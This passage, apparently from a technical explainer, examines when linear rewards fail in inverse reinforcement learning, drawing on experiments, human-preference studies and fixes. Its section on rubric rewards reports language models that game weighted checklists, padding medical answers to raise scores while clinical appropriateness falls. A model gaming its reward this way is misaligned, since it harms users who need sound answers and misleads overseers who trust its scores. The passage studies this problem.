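The constant is about 0.492. The fit explains about 5.5% of the variation in the reward, and it produces these scores:

| Blue cells | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.49 |

The fit correctly ranks a block with four blue cells above one with five, but it does so by treating every blue cell as slightly bad. It therefore ranks a block with no blue cells highest, though that block is worth 0. A program that follows this fit heads for the reddest part of the grid and passes through the rewarding blocks on its way.

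Unequal weights could rank one particular pattern of four blue cells highest. But the second-ranked pattern then differs from it in a single cell, so it has three or five blue cells and is worth 0 or −1. A random 32 × 32 grid contains any given pattern only about twice.

IRL programs fit behaviour rather than reward values, so least squares is only a guide to what they learn. For maximum entropy IRL, suppose that all 512 patterns are equally easy to reach and that the expert divides its time evenly among those with four blue cells. Each cell is then blue 4/9 of the time, and the learned weight is ln(4/5), or about −0.22. The learned policy makes each cell blue with probability 4/9, independently of the others. It has four blue cells 26% of the time and five 21% of the time, so it earns about 0.05 per step. The expert earns 1, and a policy that chose patterns at random would earn 0. The greedy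 version of the learned policy always picks the all-red pattern, which also earns 0.

The general bound is almost useless here. Even the best weighted sum differs from the true reward by E = 0.9 in its worst state, so the bound only limits the loss to 1.8 per step. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 2 per step anyway.

Adding the product of every pair of cells as a feature, 36 in all, doesn't improve the least-squares fit at all. Each product depends only on whether its two cells match, so swapping blue and red everywhere leaves it unchanged, but the swap reverses the reward because it turns four blue cells into five. Adding all 84 products of three cells as well raises the explained share to only about 15%. The reward would be exactly linear with two other features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", weighted 1 and −1.

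*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the linear method couldn't recover the reward, while a neural network reconstructed it accurately from 128 demonstrations, even though 30% of the actions in them were random. Two other nonlinear methods also struggled. The Gaussian process assumes that similar blocks have similar rewards, but here changing one cell can turn a reward of 1 into −1. Choi and Kim's algorithm builds conjunctions, and the paper estimates that it would need 2⁹ = 512 of them, one for each pattern. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a single Gaussian process did satisfactorily on the original grid but clearly worse than their stacked version on new grids.

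### Comparisons since 2025

These experiments are more than a decade old, and the linear methods in them are older, but researchers continue to assume linear rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them standard and builds its theory on them. In its setting, the program can choose the environments in which it watches the expert. This would help expose the problem with the torch, since the program could choose a shop without batteries. The expert would buy nothing there, which requires w_T to be no more than 0.3. But the shop with both items requires w_T to be more than 0.3, so no weights fit both visits.

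*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends weighted sums more explicitly. It cites Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards are generally sufficient if the features capture any nonlinearity, and adds that the weights are easy to interpret. Its method also depends on linearity. Each time a person says which of two paths they prefer, the answer rules out some of the possible weights. The defence is sound when the designer has thought of the right combinations of features.

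A recent comparison isolates the form of the reward better than the tests of 2010 did. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use maximum-entropy IRL throughout and change only the formula for the reward. In the linear version it is a weighted sum. In their new versions, the reward falls with the square of the distance between a state's features and a learned ideal point. If the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, this is a sum of separate curves,

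−½ Σᵢ (φᵢ − θᵢ)²,

so features can't interact. If it is a distance in hyperbolic space, where the geometry is curved, the sum no longer splits up in this way and features can interact.

They tested these versions on objectworld, with 50 objects on a 32 × 32 grid, 16 repeats and four new grids for transfer. Both hyperbolic versions lost less reward than the linear version, the Euclidean version and a neural network, on the original grids and on the new ones. The more strongly curved of the two did best as the number of demonstrations grew. The Euclidean version is an especially useful comparison because it has the same number of parameters as the hyperbolic ones and differs only in geometry. But objectworld's reward depends on an interaction by design, so the result is weak evidence about tasks in general.

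Rusu and colleagues also tried the methods on the recorded paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were a visitor's distances from 13 exhibits and their position in the room. Nobody knows the visitors' true reward, so the researchers couldn't calculate an expected value difference. They had each learned policy generate ten walks from each visitor's starting point and measured how far these strayed from the real path. The more strongly curved version's walks strayed least, both on average and at the end. That version has 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for the neural network.

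The museum test is small, with 18 paths for training, four for tuning and four for the final comparison. It also shows that a program won't necessarily learn an interaction just because its reward can express one. The researchers measured a double difference for pairs of exhibits under each fitted reward. It was close to zero under the neural network's reward, although a network can represent any interaction. Under the hyperbolic rewards, interactions were stronger between exhibits that the same visitors tended to approach, even after the researchers allowed for how close together the exhibits were. That could mean that visitors value certain exhibits in combination, or that there are groups of visitors with different tastes, each with its own linear reward.

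## Do people's actual preferences take these forms?

The experiments so far used preferences that researchers wrote themselves, except for a few small tests, such as those with the recorded human drivers on the simulated highway and the 12 people who taught a robot arm. Evidence from real people is more mixed. Interactions are common when people explain their choices or write down what they want, but a weighted sum often predicts their ordinary choices almost as well as a more flexible model.

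### Taxi routes in San Francisco

Choi and Kim tested their conjunction-building algorithm on GPS records of 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis. The trips averaged 2.27 miles, and the map had 20,531 road segments. The simple features were each road's type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. As in the Pittsburgh taxi study, the same set of weights applied to every destination.

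The researchers compared their algorithm with four methods that couldn't combine features. One took the shortest path, and another used weights set by counting how often drivers chose roads with each feature. The other two were maximum-entropy IRL and a form of Bayesian IRL that returns the most probable weights. In the results below, turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of the distance on the right roads.

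| Method | Turn accuracy | Route accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights from counts | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian IRL, learned conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Conjunctions gave the best results, but only by 1.3 points on turns and 1.8 on routes. The two linear IRL methods differ by more than 4 points on both measures, so the fitting method mattered more here than the ability to combine features. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both methods use the same model of how drivers choose. Their route accuracies have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7 points, so part of the gap could be chance. The conjunction learner also discards irrelevant features, which may have helped it even where features don't interact.

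Six of the nine terms in its final reward are single features, such as "hard left turn". The clearest interaction is between turns and highways. The type of road changes how bad a left turn is, but never makes it good. Compared with going straight, a soft left turn lowers the reward by 0.24 on an ordinary street and by 2.22 on a highway. A soft right turn, which is how drivers take an exit ramp, lowers it by 0.24 on both.

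### When praise turns into punishment

A change of sign did appear in an experiment on feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

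The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw a passable dog that took a needlessly long detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. All the trainers were therefore judging the same first step, but their average feedback was:

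- 9.8 if the dog had been bad;
- −18.3 if it had been passable;
- −10.8 if it had been good.

The first group differed significantly from the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

No reward based only on the dog's position and action can reproduce this feedback, because the same step needs a positive score in one case and a negative score in the others. But the trainers' preference may have been simple, since a penalty for each green square and a small penalty for each step would express their instructions. They seem to have used the slider to tell the dog whether it was improving.

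MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the value of an action minus the value of what the learner usually does. If crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10, a dog that used to cross the green gets 6 for taking the detour, and one that used to take the shortest path gets −4. A dog that always takes the detour gets 0 under this formula. The trainers punished that dog, so they were probably also comparing its behavior with what they wanted it to do. A program that treats feedback as reward could therefore find a context reversal that comes from how people teach rather than from what they prefer.

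### Choosing between kidney patients

One way to find out how people combine features is to ask them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and compared three pairs of patients. Each patient's description gave the years of life they would gain, number of dependents, obesity level, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

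Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear versions of a feature. Three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, which a yes-or-no feature can express. Other answers involved interactions between features. Two participants said that a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough to be likely to have young children.

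Some rules don't fit any reward on patients. One participant looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the two patients were close on that measure. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A beats B and B beats C, because in both pairs the years are close and the first patient has more dependents. But C beats A, because their years differ by eight, which is not close. No reward can score A above B, B above C and C above A, whatever features it uses. Which feature decides the choice depends on which two patients are compared, just as a choice in the decoy effect depends on the other options available.

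Four other participants did add things up, giving each patient points in the difficult cases, whereas eight chose by a single important feature. When the researchers described five strategies, many participants said that weighing and adding features was closest to their own, though they could give only relative weights. Four participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview, so some of the apparent complexity may be indecision. The researchers had also chosen two of the three pairs because people in an earlier study often answered them differently on different days, and easier choices may involve simpler reasoning.

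In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested how much these complications matter for prediction. They used kidney choices from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants, and fitted a separate model to each person. Their own model learns a curve for each feature and lets one feature change the curves of the others. They also simulated five people who followed rules reported in the interviews, such as thresholds. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

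| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Curves that can depend on one feature | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The weighted sum predicted real people's choices with an accuracy within one percentage point of the best model's. But it also predicted 85% of the choices of simulated people who were designed to use something other than a plain weighted sum. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that someone adds up features.

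According to the fitted curves, one real participant valued extra years of life only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum correctly identified dependents and alcohol use as the most important features, but it missed this interaction because it gave extra years the same value for every patient. Its accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% for the model that found the interaction, and both figures varied by 4 or 5 points between random splits of the data.

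Moral philosophers disagree about whether reasons add up. Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticises arguments that compare two cases differing in one factor and assume that the factor makes the same difference everywhere. Killing may usually be worse than letting die, yet pushing a murderous attacker into a pit may be no worse than failing to warn them about it. Self-defence would then cancel the difference between the two acts instead of adding a fixed amount in favour of each. Jonathan Dancy argues that the same consideration can even count for one act and against another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. One reply is that the reason is innocent pleasure, not pleasure as such, and that innocent pleasure always counts in favour. This preserves addition just as a combined feature preserves a weighted sum, and it has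 the same drawback, because someone has to work out beforehand which pleasures are innocent.

### Why weighted sums predict so well

The weighted sum's success on the kidney data fits decades of research. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that weighted sums can predict outcomes such as students' later success better than experts do, even with crude weights. Equal weights often work if each feature counts in the right direction. Cousins and colleagues cite Dawes and studies from 1993 to 2015 as evidence that simple models also predict people's own responses well.

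A weighted sum can predict preferences well even when features interact. One reason is that many interactions change only the size of a feature's effect, so a fixed weight can still have the right sign. Another is that each combination of features affects measured accuracy only in proportion to how often it occurs, so errors on rare combinations have little effect.

The torch and batteries show how much this can hide. Suppose that people have a torch 90% of the time and, independently, batteries 90% of the time. With the same values as before, the best least-squares fit is

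0.9a + 0.9b − 0.81,

where a and b are 1 for having a torch and having batteries.

| What the person has | How often | True value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Torch only | 9% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Batteries only | 9% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 1% | 0 | −0.81 |

The fit explains 95% of the variation in value, but it assigns a torch a value of 0.9 even for someone without batteries. In general, if each item is present with probability p, a weighted sum explains 2p/(1+p) of the variation, which is 67% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.1.

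The weighted sum is a good choice for someone who only wants to predict typical cases. It is riskier as a target for a program to maximise, because the program can make a rare combination of features common if the weights overvalue it.

### Checklists for language models

Companies and researchers now train language models on weighted sums of this kind. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria that serve as the features. A second language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls adding up the scores the default.

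*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of training a 4-billion-parameter model on such a reward for medical questions. It measures coverage, the model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
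|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When the model was trained on the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the sum as a correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and it is much easier to produce.

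This incentive appeared before any training, in edits to the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria counted only in complete groups, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3. Meeting one criterion in a group raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that all the others are met. If there are two others, with independent chances of 0.9 and 0.2, meeting it adds 18% of the group's weight on average.

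Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding them up caused part of the problem. Strict conjunctions may not be the best remedy, though, since a version of the rewritten groups that gave partial credit scored 36.3, about the same as the all-or-nothing version. No version came close to the original 54.1, perhaps because the groups' scores are still added together and extra material is still rewarded. The effect also depends on the subject, since training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks.

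Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model while judges without one preferred the original. They attribute this instead to rubrics that don't adequately cover faults such as factual errors and irrelevance, which would make the problem a missing feature rather than an interaction. The two explanations can both be true, since regrouping the criteria recovered only part of the loss.

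Their study also suggests that writing a conjunction into a criterion may not be enough. They collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training accepted a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In about a third of these cases, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one.

Better weights can help even if the criteria don't interact. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, as examiners do with answers to test questions. Their method scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary rubric training. In the standard form of the two-parameter model they use, the estimate of quality depends on the verdicts only through a weighted sum, so the gain doesn't require interactions between criteria.

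Other researchers have added vetoes. In *CARE* (2026), the reward falls to zero if a response breaks any of the rules against gaming the rubric. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, similarly withdraws credit when a response falls into a listed pitfall. A veto interacts with every other criterion, because meeting the others adds nothing to a vetoed response.

Strict conditions can do harm when the judge makes mistakes, however. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, link criteria that depend on each other. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on whether the facts are right. Suppose the judge gives a 0.9 chance that a response uses evidence well but only a 0.3 chance that its facts are right. A weighted sum counts the first criterion at 0.9, and a strict condition counts it at 0. Their method keeps 20% of the credit when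 an important condition fails, which gives

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40.

They trained two language models with each kind of reward and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Scores averaged 66.5 with the weighted sum, about 64 with strict conditions and 73.3 with the softer version. On the medical test, linking criteria at random did slightly worse than not linking them, so the gain depended on having the right links.

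Lv and colleagues also tried writing each condition into the criterion and then adding up the scores as usual. This method keeps the weighted sum but applies it to combined features. It scored 70.2, which achieved a little over half of the full improvement.

Their work also gives a rough idea of how common interactions are in criteria that people write. They looked for links in 5,000 medical rubrics of about 11 criteria each and found at least one in 92% of the rubrics. Two people checked a sample of 180 links from all three subjects and judged 92% of them valid.

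## How can one notice the failure, and what is the least that must be added?

Before relying on a weighted sum fitted to someone's behaviour, an engineer can check whether it misses interactions between features. Some checks need only the existing recordings. Others require the person to answer new questions, which takes more of their time but gives clearer results.

### Comparing predictions with single actions

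Matching feature averages are not a useful check, because maximum-entropy IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, matches them by design.

The engineer should instead compare the model with single actions, sorted by situation. Take the driver who always speeds on an open road and never beside the police, who are nearby 20% of the time. A linear learner with the features "speeding" and "police nearby" predicts the same rate of speeding everywhere:

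| Situation | Predicted speeding | Actual speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 80% | 100% |
| Police nearby | 80% | 0% |
| All moments | 80% | 80% |

If the driver slowed down at random one time in five, all three rows would show 80% in both columns. Noise makes single actions hard to predict, but it doesn't make the errors depend on the situation.

If the model predicts badly and its errors follow no pattern in the recorded features, the driver may be reacting to something missing from the data, such as a nervous passenger. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much this could matter by giving each recording a hidden factor that stands for all the relevant missing information, without trying to reconstruct it. The less this factor could explain, the more confidently an engineer can use the recorded features.

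### Refitting the weights in each context

The engineer can also split the recordings by context and refit the weights in each part. Suppose a less consistent driver speeds 73% of the time on an open road and 27% of the time beside the police. The logistic formula gives speeding a weight of 1 in the first context and −1 in the second. In the interaction expansion these weights are w₁ and w₁ + w₁₂, so the change of −2 estimates the double difference. With 100 recorded moments in each context, the standard error of the change is about 0.32, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

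A change in the size of the weights is weaker evidence. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if an expert acts more consistently or less consistently than assumed, the effect is the same as multiplying all the weights by one number. If every weight halves at night, the driver may have the same preferences but act on them less consistently because of tiredness.

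If one weight halves and the others don't, the driver may be paying less attention to that feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own level of attention, βᵢ, which is zero or more:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(path)).

Here θᵢ is the true weight. Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so we can't tell from recordings alone whether someone doesn't care about a feature or wasn't attending to it. But because βᵢ can't be negative, inattention can't turn a positive weight into a negative one.

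A change of sign can have another cause. A driver who dislikes speeding in the wet but is indifferent to the police can seem to slow down for them if they mostly patrol wet roads and the data don't record rain. Adding the product of speed and police presence would improve predictions on these roads, but the predictions would be wrong where the police patrol dry ones.

Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for more demonstrations when it is unclear whether a person was attending to a feature. Their program measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations and compares this with its variation in simulated demonstrations that either optimise or ignore the feature. If the distance from a laptop varies widely, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain about this feature and asks for more demonstrations that take the distance into account. In simulation and with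 a real robot arm, these requests recovered the reward better than random requests. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which comparisons a person should answer.

Both methods assume a linear reward, so an interaction between features could mislead them. Someone who keeps a pan away from a hot stove but ignores a cold one will also produce widely varying distances. More demonstrations would then only give a more precise average weight. Measuring variation separately for hot and cold stoves would be more informative.

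### Asking about the combination

A pair of gambles can measure the double difference directly. Offer the person both features with probability p and otherwise neither, or a coin toss between the first feature alone and the second alone. Then adjust p until they are indifferent. At that probability, p\*,

p\*·r(1,1) + (1 − p\*)·r(0,0) = ½[r(1,0) + r(0,1)],

which rearranges to

double difference = (1 − 2p\*)·[r(1,1) − r(0,0)].

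Someone for whom the features don't interact will be indifferent at p = 1/2. In the health and wealth example, p\* is 0.3 and having both is worth 5 more than having neither, so the double difference is (1 − 2 × 0.3) × 5 = 2. For two spare keys to the same door, p\* is 1 and the double difference is −1. The tea drinker who wants sugar or honey but not both prefers the coin toss at every p, which shows that the features interact but not how strongly.

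A person's dislike of risk can distort their answer about a single gamble, since it might leave them with nothing. The engineer can instead ask about thirty evenings, with both items on some and neither on the rest. This is also closer to what a policy does, which is to visit different states for different shares of the time.

An engineer can detect a context reversal with only two ordinary comparisons, by asking about the same two options in each context and keeping everything else the same.

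### Swapping the order of two subtasks

To test whether order matters, the engineer can ask the owner of the bare wall to compare priming then painting with painting then priming. Discounting alone can produce a preference for priming first, so the engineer can also ask the owner to compare priming then painting with priming twice. No discounted reward on states can score "prime, paint" higher in both comparisons. If the owner prefers it in both, either the past matters or the date does. The date might matter because the owner expects rain on the first day, for example. To exclude the date, the engineer can measure the double difference with "prime on day one" and "paint on day two" as the two features. This difference is zero for any reward that adds up over steps, even one that changes from day to day.

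### Estimating whether any weights fit

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot that estimates how well any of its available hypotheses explain a person's input. The probability of a demonstrated path x is

P(x) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) lists the path's feature totals, θ·Φ(x) is its cost, and β is the robot's "situational confidence". When β is near zero, the person seems to be moving at random. Doubling θ and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the length of θ at 1. Their program then computes a joint probability for 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. If every set of weights is most probable at a low β, none of them explains the demonstration well, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

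Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, confidence was low for all 19 sets, and distance from the body wasn't one of the features.

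The result changed when people gave the same kind of demonstration from a different starting position. The robot became confident that people cared about the laptop when their paths avoided both the laptop and their bodies, but its confidence stayed low when their paths ignored the laptop. Given all 12 demonstrations, the robot slightly favoured the laptop as an explanation, but with less confidence than when people had actually avoided it. A correlated feature can therefore hide the problem unless some demonstrations break the correlation.

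False alarms also occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, although lowering the arm immediately would have given the best total for that feature. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, but all 12 together identified the right weights.

Bobu and colleagues extended the method to physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot arm while it works. The program calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the only known feature is height and the person pushes mostly sideways, a much smaller downward push would have changed the height as much, so the person is probably correcting something other than height. The program then changes its weights less.

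In a study with 12 people and four tasks, this left the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour when it lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning from their corrections, though without the feature the robot still couldn't learn what they wanted.

Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people choose, so low confidence doesn't identify the cause. High confidence doesn't prove a good fit either, especially for interactions, which these experiments didn't test. For the consistent driver, if the weight on speeding is fixed at 1 and police are nearby a fraction q of the time, the confidence β is ln((1 − q)/q). That is 0 when q is 0.5, 1.39 when it is 0.2 and 2.94 when it is 0.05. β rises as the exception gets rarer, even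 though the weights ignore the exception. Estimating β separately in each context would avoid this, because the driver is perfectly consistent within each one.

### The smallest addition

Once a check has identified an interaction, the repair can be small. For two yes-or-no features,

w₁a + w₂b + w₁₂ab = (w₁ + w₁₂b)a + w₂b.

The left side adds a product to the weighted sum, and the right side lets the weight on a depend on b. Both sides give the same reward, so a conjunctive preference and a context reversal require the same added term.

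| Preference | Smallest addition | Extra weights |
|---|---|---|
| Torch and batteries together | Their product | 1 |
| Window open in the heat, closed in the cold | The product of "window open" and "freezing", or a separate weight on the window in each context | 1 |
| Primer before paint | The memory feature "already primed", and its product with painting | 1 for the product, and up to twice as many states |

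The memory feature may not need a weight of its own, since being primed has no value to the owner until the robot paints.

If a context has n possible values and changes the weights on k features, giving each value its own weights adds k(n − 1) numbers to learn. When contexts are too varied to list, as with the prompts given to a language model, a program can compute the weights from the context or use calibrated features.

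The engineer may not know which product to add. Ten yes-or-no features have 45 products of two features, 120 products of three, and 1,013 products of two or more in total. With the 10 single features and a constant, that makes 1,024 terms, enough to express any reward on the 1,024 combinations of the features.

Abbeel and Ng's bound gives a rough idea of how many more demonstrations the extra terms require. For a 10% chance of failure, adding all 45 pairs multiplies the bound by about 7, and adding all 1,013 conjunctions multiplies it by about 190. The bound covers the worst case, so a program may need far fewer demonstrations in practice.

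Leaving out a product, or adding an unnecessary one, sometimes does little harm. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) simulate an eight-zone building. A designer chooses the insulation and airflow, and a separate controller runs the heating and cooling. The designer's program infers the controller's reward from its behaviour and uses that reward to predict how the controller will respond to changes in the building.

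When the true reward included products of temperatures in different zones but the model allowed only squares of single temperatures, the designer's score was between −128.4 and −129.5. With the right features it was −129.6, and ignoring the controller's response gave −153.2. Adding two unnecessary products to the model gave −131.8, and adding five gave −130.9. But these scores measure the designer's success, not how well the inferred reward describes the controller, so the missing products may just have mattered little to the designer's task.

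### A prior over conjunctions

Choi and Kim let the program search for useful conjunctions, with a prior that favours short lists of them. The prior has three parts:

- Each simple feature is either available or not, and the prior favours making few available.
- An "Indian buffet process" decides which simple features belong to which conjunctions.
- Each feature in a conjunction has an even chance of being negated, as in "not near the police".

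The buffet process takes its name from a story about customers who choose dishes one after another. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, with average α. Customer i takes each dish already chosen with a probability equal to the number of earlier customers who took it, divided by i, and then takes a random number of new dishes, with average α/i. Here the customers are simple features and the dishes are conjunctions.

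The average number of dishes for M customers is α(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/M), which grows slowly with M. Choi and Kim's objectworld tests with four colours had 128 simple features, each indicating whether the nearest object of a given colour was closer than a given distance. With α = 1, the buffet process generates only about five conjunctions on average, although roughly 10⁶¹ are possible. Every conjunction remains possible, so strong evidence can still add an unlikely one.

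To fit the model, the program repeatedly proposes small changes. It may add, remove or negate a feature in a conjunction, create a new conjunction, or adjust a weight. It tends to keep changes that make the recorded actions more probable, unless the resulting model has a much lower prior probability.

In Choi and Kim's version of objectworld, let A mean "less than 3 cells from the first colour" and B mean "less than 2 cells from the second". The true reward is 1 when both hold, −2 when only A holds, and 0 otherwise, which is

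−2A + 3AB.

The program learned four features, where C means "less than 9 cells from a third colour":

| Learned feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B | 8.61 |
| A and not B | −11.53 |
| A and not B, and C | −7.29 |
| Not C | 0.51 |

The learned weights look different from the true ones, partly because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Near the third colour, the learned reward is 8.61 when A and B both hold, −11.53 − 7.29 = −18.82 when only A holds, and 0 otherwise. That equals −18.82A + 27.43AB, and dividing by 9.3 gives −2.02A + 2.95AB, which is very close to the true reward. Further from the third colour, the penalty for A without B is too small. The third colour has no effect on the true reward, so the learned reward includes the right interaction but also an unnecessary one.

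An engineer can read this list and question the role of the third colour. Levine and colleagues' earlier conjunction learner produced 21 features on the same task, partly because only one conjunction could apply in each state.

### When the reward depends on a count

Conjunctions are a poor choice when the reward depends on how many features hold rather than which ones, as in Binaryworld. In the version used by Jin and colleagues, the reward is 1 when exactly four of nine cells are blue, −1 when exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

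A conjunction that leaves out even one cell can't determine the count, because that cell might be blue or red. Conjunctions of all nine cells can, but there are 126 patterns with four blue cells and 126 with five, so this approach takes 252 of them. Products without negation do no better. In the interaction expansion, the coefficient on a group of j cells is zero when j is below four, and otherwise

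(−1)ʲ · (j + 1 choose 5).

This gives a weight of 1 to each product of four cells, −6 to each product of five and −252 to the product of all nine. Altogether, 382 products have nonzero weights, and large positive and negative terms have to cancel almost everywhere.

If the engineer supplies k, the number of blue cells, then indicators for k = 4 and k = 5 are enough. An engineer who suspects that a count matters can plot the model's errors against that count before trying any conjunctions.

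A neural network can also build the count for itself. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a network made of rectified linear units, which compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. Writing [x] for the larger of x and 0, the reward is exactly

[k − 3] − 3[k − 4] + 3[k − 5] − [k − 6],

so four units are enough. To train the network, the program compares how often the expert visits each state with how often its own policy does, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A linear learner compares only feature totals. The drawback is that a network's weights are harder to read than Choi and Kim's short list.

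### Learning what must be remembered

If order matters, the program has to find the right memory as well as the right products. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to learn a reward machine from an expert's behaviour without observing any rewards. Their earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), assumed that the program was given labels for the events that had happened, such as "the robot reached the coffee machine". The new method also has to learn these labels from the states alone.

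The method looks for pairs of histories that end in the same place but are followed by different behaviour. Suppose a robot at one spot in a corridor turns left after one history and right after another. The reward machine must be in a different state after each history, perhaps "no coffee yet" and "has coffee". Each pair becomes a logical condition, and a solver searches for a set of labels and transitions that satisfies all the conditions.

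Shehab and colleagues prove a limit on how long the histories need to be. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u states, histories of length

|S|·u²

are sufficient, and longer ones can't rule out any more candidates. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a candidate side by side. At each step there is an environment state, a state of the true machine and a state of the candidate, so there are at most |S|·u² combinations. A longer history must repeat one of them. Cutting out the steps between the repeats leaves both machines in the same final states. If a candidate wrongly treats two long histories alike, it therefore also treats two short ones alike, and the solver would already have rejected it.

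Tests of the method used a grid of 16 cells. In one task the robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order, which requires a machine with four states, so the proven limit on the length of history needed is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice, nine steps were enough. The solver found 36 solutions, and all were the true machine with its states and labels renamed. The method also recovered the machine for a task of collecting and delivering goods while avoiding a danger zone.

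Even at nine steps, there were about 414 million pairs of histories with different behaviour. Shehab and colleagues therefore wrote an active version, which queries the expert on pairs that lead to the same machine state in roughly half of the remaining candidates and to different states in the rest. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the program can reject the candidates in which they lead to the same state, which is about half. If the expert behaves the same way, the program can't reject any, because different machine states can lead to the same behaviour. This version stored about 292,000 pairs and took half the time. In its better setting, it found the true machine in 96.6% of trials by a depth of 13 steps.

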